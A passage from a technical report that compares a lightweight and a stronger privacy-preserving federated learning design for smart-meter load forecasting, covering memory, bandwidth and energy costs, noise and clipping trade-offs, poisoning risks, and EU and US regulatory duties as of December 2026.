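The table starts from the 42 kB model. The lightweight design runs on the meter and uses masks and noise shares. In the strong design, the meter trains the model and passes its update to a home hub, which encrypts the update and creates the proofs.

| | Cheap design, meter | Strong design, home hub |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 116 to 136 kB | Several megabytes |
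| Download | 42 kB | 42 kB |
| Upload | 42 kB | 474 kB |
| Key shares, both directions | 20 kB | Included in the upload |
| Computation besides training | About 8 s | About 15 s on an M4 core, perhaps 150 s on a hub |
| Time on a one-kilobit link | 14 minutes | Over an hour |
| Energy | About 0.2 Wh | 72 Wh a day if the hub draws 3 W |

The meter's memory holds the weights, a gradient of the same size, the keys and an encrypted connection. According to *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026), such a connection takes about 42 kB on an ESP32 by default, as much as the model, or 22 kB if the software allocates memory only as needed.

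The energy figure for the meter is a rough estimate. Duttagupta, Zhao and Shreejith (2024), in *Exploring Lightweight Federated Learning for Distributed Load Forecasting*, ran a forecaster with 5,569 weights on an Arduino board. A day of training and forecasting used 50 mWh on top of the 440 mWh the board used when idle. Scaling the 50 mWh to the larger network gives about 95 mWh. A radio that draws 0.5 W for 14 minutes adds 115 mWh.

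The energy use hardly matters for an electricity meter, but 100 rounds would use about 30% of a gas meter's 70 Wh battery, so gas meters should contribute only simple statistics. The hub needs far more energy than the training does, but its 72 Wh is still only 1% of a home's daily use of 7.2 kWh. Committee members also have to download 1.1 MB per round, which rules out the slow link.

The proof system in the strong design works with lengths that are powers of two, so a slightly smaller network would save a lot of time and data. Reducing the hidden layers from 64 to 52 outputs leaves 7,848 weights, which fit into the next smaller length, 8,192. The proofs then take half as long, and the upload falls to about 390 kB.

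### Measures that help or hinder one another

Clipping updates to a smaller limit C reduces both the noise that the total needs and the damage a compromised meter can do. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which setting the limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all attacks that rely on exaggerated updates. In this fleet, updates from 500 honest homes would exceed that limit, and many of those homes might have heat pumps or electric cars. The utility should compare the forecast errors for those homes at several values of C.

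Noise also lets devices send fewer digits. For 5,000 devices, *Armadillo* restricts every entry to a whole number from −6 to 6. With random rounding, this adds an error of at most 0.07C to each entry of the total, which is negligible compared with noise of 25C.

Noise shares and size proofs conflict. A noise share of 0.35C in each of 10,416 entries is about 36C long, far longer than the update it protects. A server that receives only the noisy update would have to raise its limit to at least 36C, and a compromised meter could then send an update that large. The strong design avoids this by checking the updates first and adding the noise to their total.

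A single total for the whole fleet gives the best privacy for a given amount of noise, but the utility can no longer compare groups to find attackers. The noise in the total has a length of about 2,550C, so even a false update of length 1,000C might not stand out. That update would move the average by 0.2C, 20 times as far as 50 meters that stay within the limit could move it in one round.

Noise can also hide the effect of rare homes on the model. If the updates from two similar homes point in the same direction for 100 rounds, they add up to 200C, less than the accumulated noise of 250C in that direction. Fifty such homes, or 50 compromised meters, reach 5,000C and clearly affect the model. A limit on update size cannot separate these two groups, because both send updates of the permitted length.

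Adding full noise to the total makes some measures unnecessary, including the threshold Suimon and colleagues use to hide entries of the sum that have too few contributors. The noise already protects a single home, and the threshold might also withhold what a few heat-pump homes contribute. Omitting the threshold also saves work, mostly on the server, where recovering from dropouts accounted for most of the extra time in the researchers' test.

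### Two complete designs and their remaining risks

In the cheap design, the utility runs one server and registers the keys, the masks depend on the model, and the meters add shares of the noise. The strong design adds home hubs with size proofs, an attested server in an independent data centre, noise on the total and independent enrolment. Its parts come from separate systems, so the utility would have to test them together.

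| Risk | Cheap design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads one home's update | Low | Low |
| The utility enrols fake meters | High | Low, if the enrolment body is independent |
| The server sends out different models | Low, because the masks don't cancel | Low |
| One meter sends a huge update | High, and the utility cannot trace it | Low, because the proof fails |
| 50 meters plant a backdoor with small updates | High | Moderate to high |
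| Meters train on false readings | High | High, within the size limit |
| An outsider tests whether a home was in the training data | Low at ε = 2, if enough meters add noise | Low at ε = 2 |
| Someone breaks the server's isolated hardware | Does not apply | Exposes the exact total, but no single update |
| Many devices share a flaw | High | High |

A flaw shared by many hubs could weaken the privacy of the strong design. With the settings in *Armadillo*, up to 76 of the 512 committee members can pool their shares without learning anything about a key. If an attacker used the flaw to take over 15% of the hubs, about 76 committee members would probably be compromised. An attacker who also controlled the server could then begin to learn about individual updates. Buying hubs from several manufacturers helps only if no single model makes up a large part of the committee.

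The cheap design is good enough for a trial in which forecasts don't directly affect the grid. It is a poor choice for controlling heaters or car chargers, because one compromised meter can ruin the model. A utility that cannot install hubs could have the meters send clipped updates to an attested program, which checks each update's length and adds the noise. This needs no proofs and only the 42 kB upload, but anyone who broke the hardware's security would see every home's update.

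### Legal duties as of December 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include connected meters and hubs. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single platform, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The full product rules follow in December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

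The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty covers older products, even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. The other rules apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A software update that adds training to existing meters might count as one of these modifications, so the utility should settle this with the manufacturer before installing it. The reporting duty also depends on what the manufacturer knows, so the utility's contract should require the utility to tell the manufacturer about evidence of attacks, such as a series of failed proofs from one hub model.

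The choice of a hub also has legal consequences. Prighter's *Annex IV Critical Products with Digital Elements*, a copy of that part of the Act, lists smart meter gateways as critical. The definition reproduced by Springlex (2025) covers products that control communication between parts of a metering system and authorised third parties such as utilities. A hub that forwards a meter's updates could well meet it.

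Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. It could apply if the forecaster were a safety component in the electricity supply, but a forecaster that only guides purchasing probably isn't one. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

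In the United States, NIST published a draft revision of its IoT guidance, SP 800-213, in June 2026, announced in *Establishing IoT Product Cybersecurity Requirements for the Federal Government* (2026). Comments closed on 24 August, according to it-daily's *IoT security framework update*. The guidance is for federal agencies that buy IoT products, so it does not bind a private utility. It treats each product as one element of a larger system, which suits a fleet whose security depends on meters, hubs and servers together. NIST has already completed a separate guide for manufacturers, Fagan, Megas and colleagues' *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (2026).
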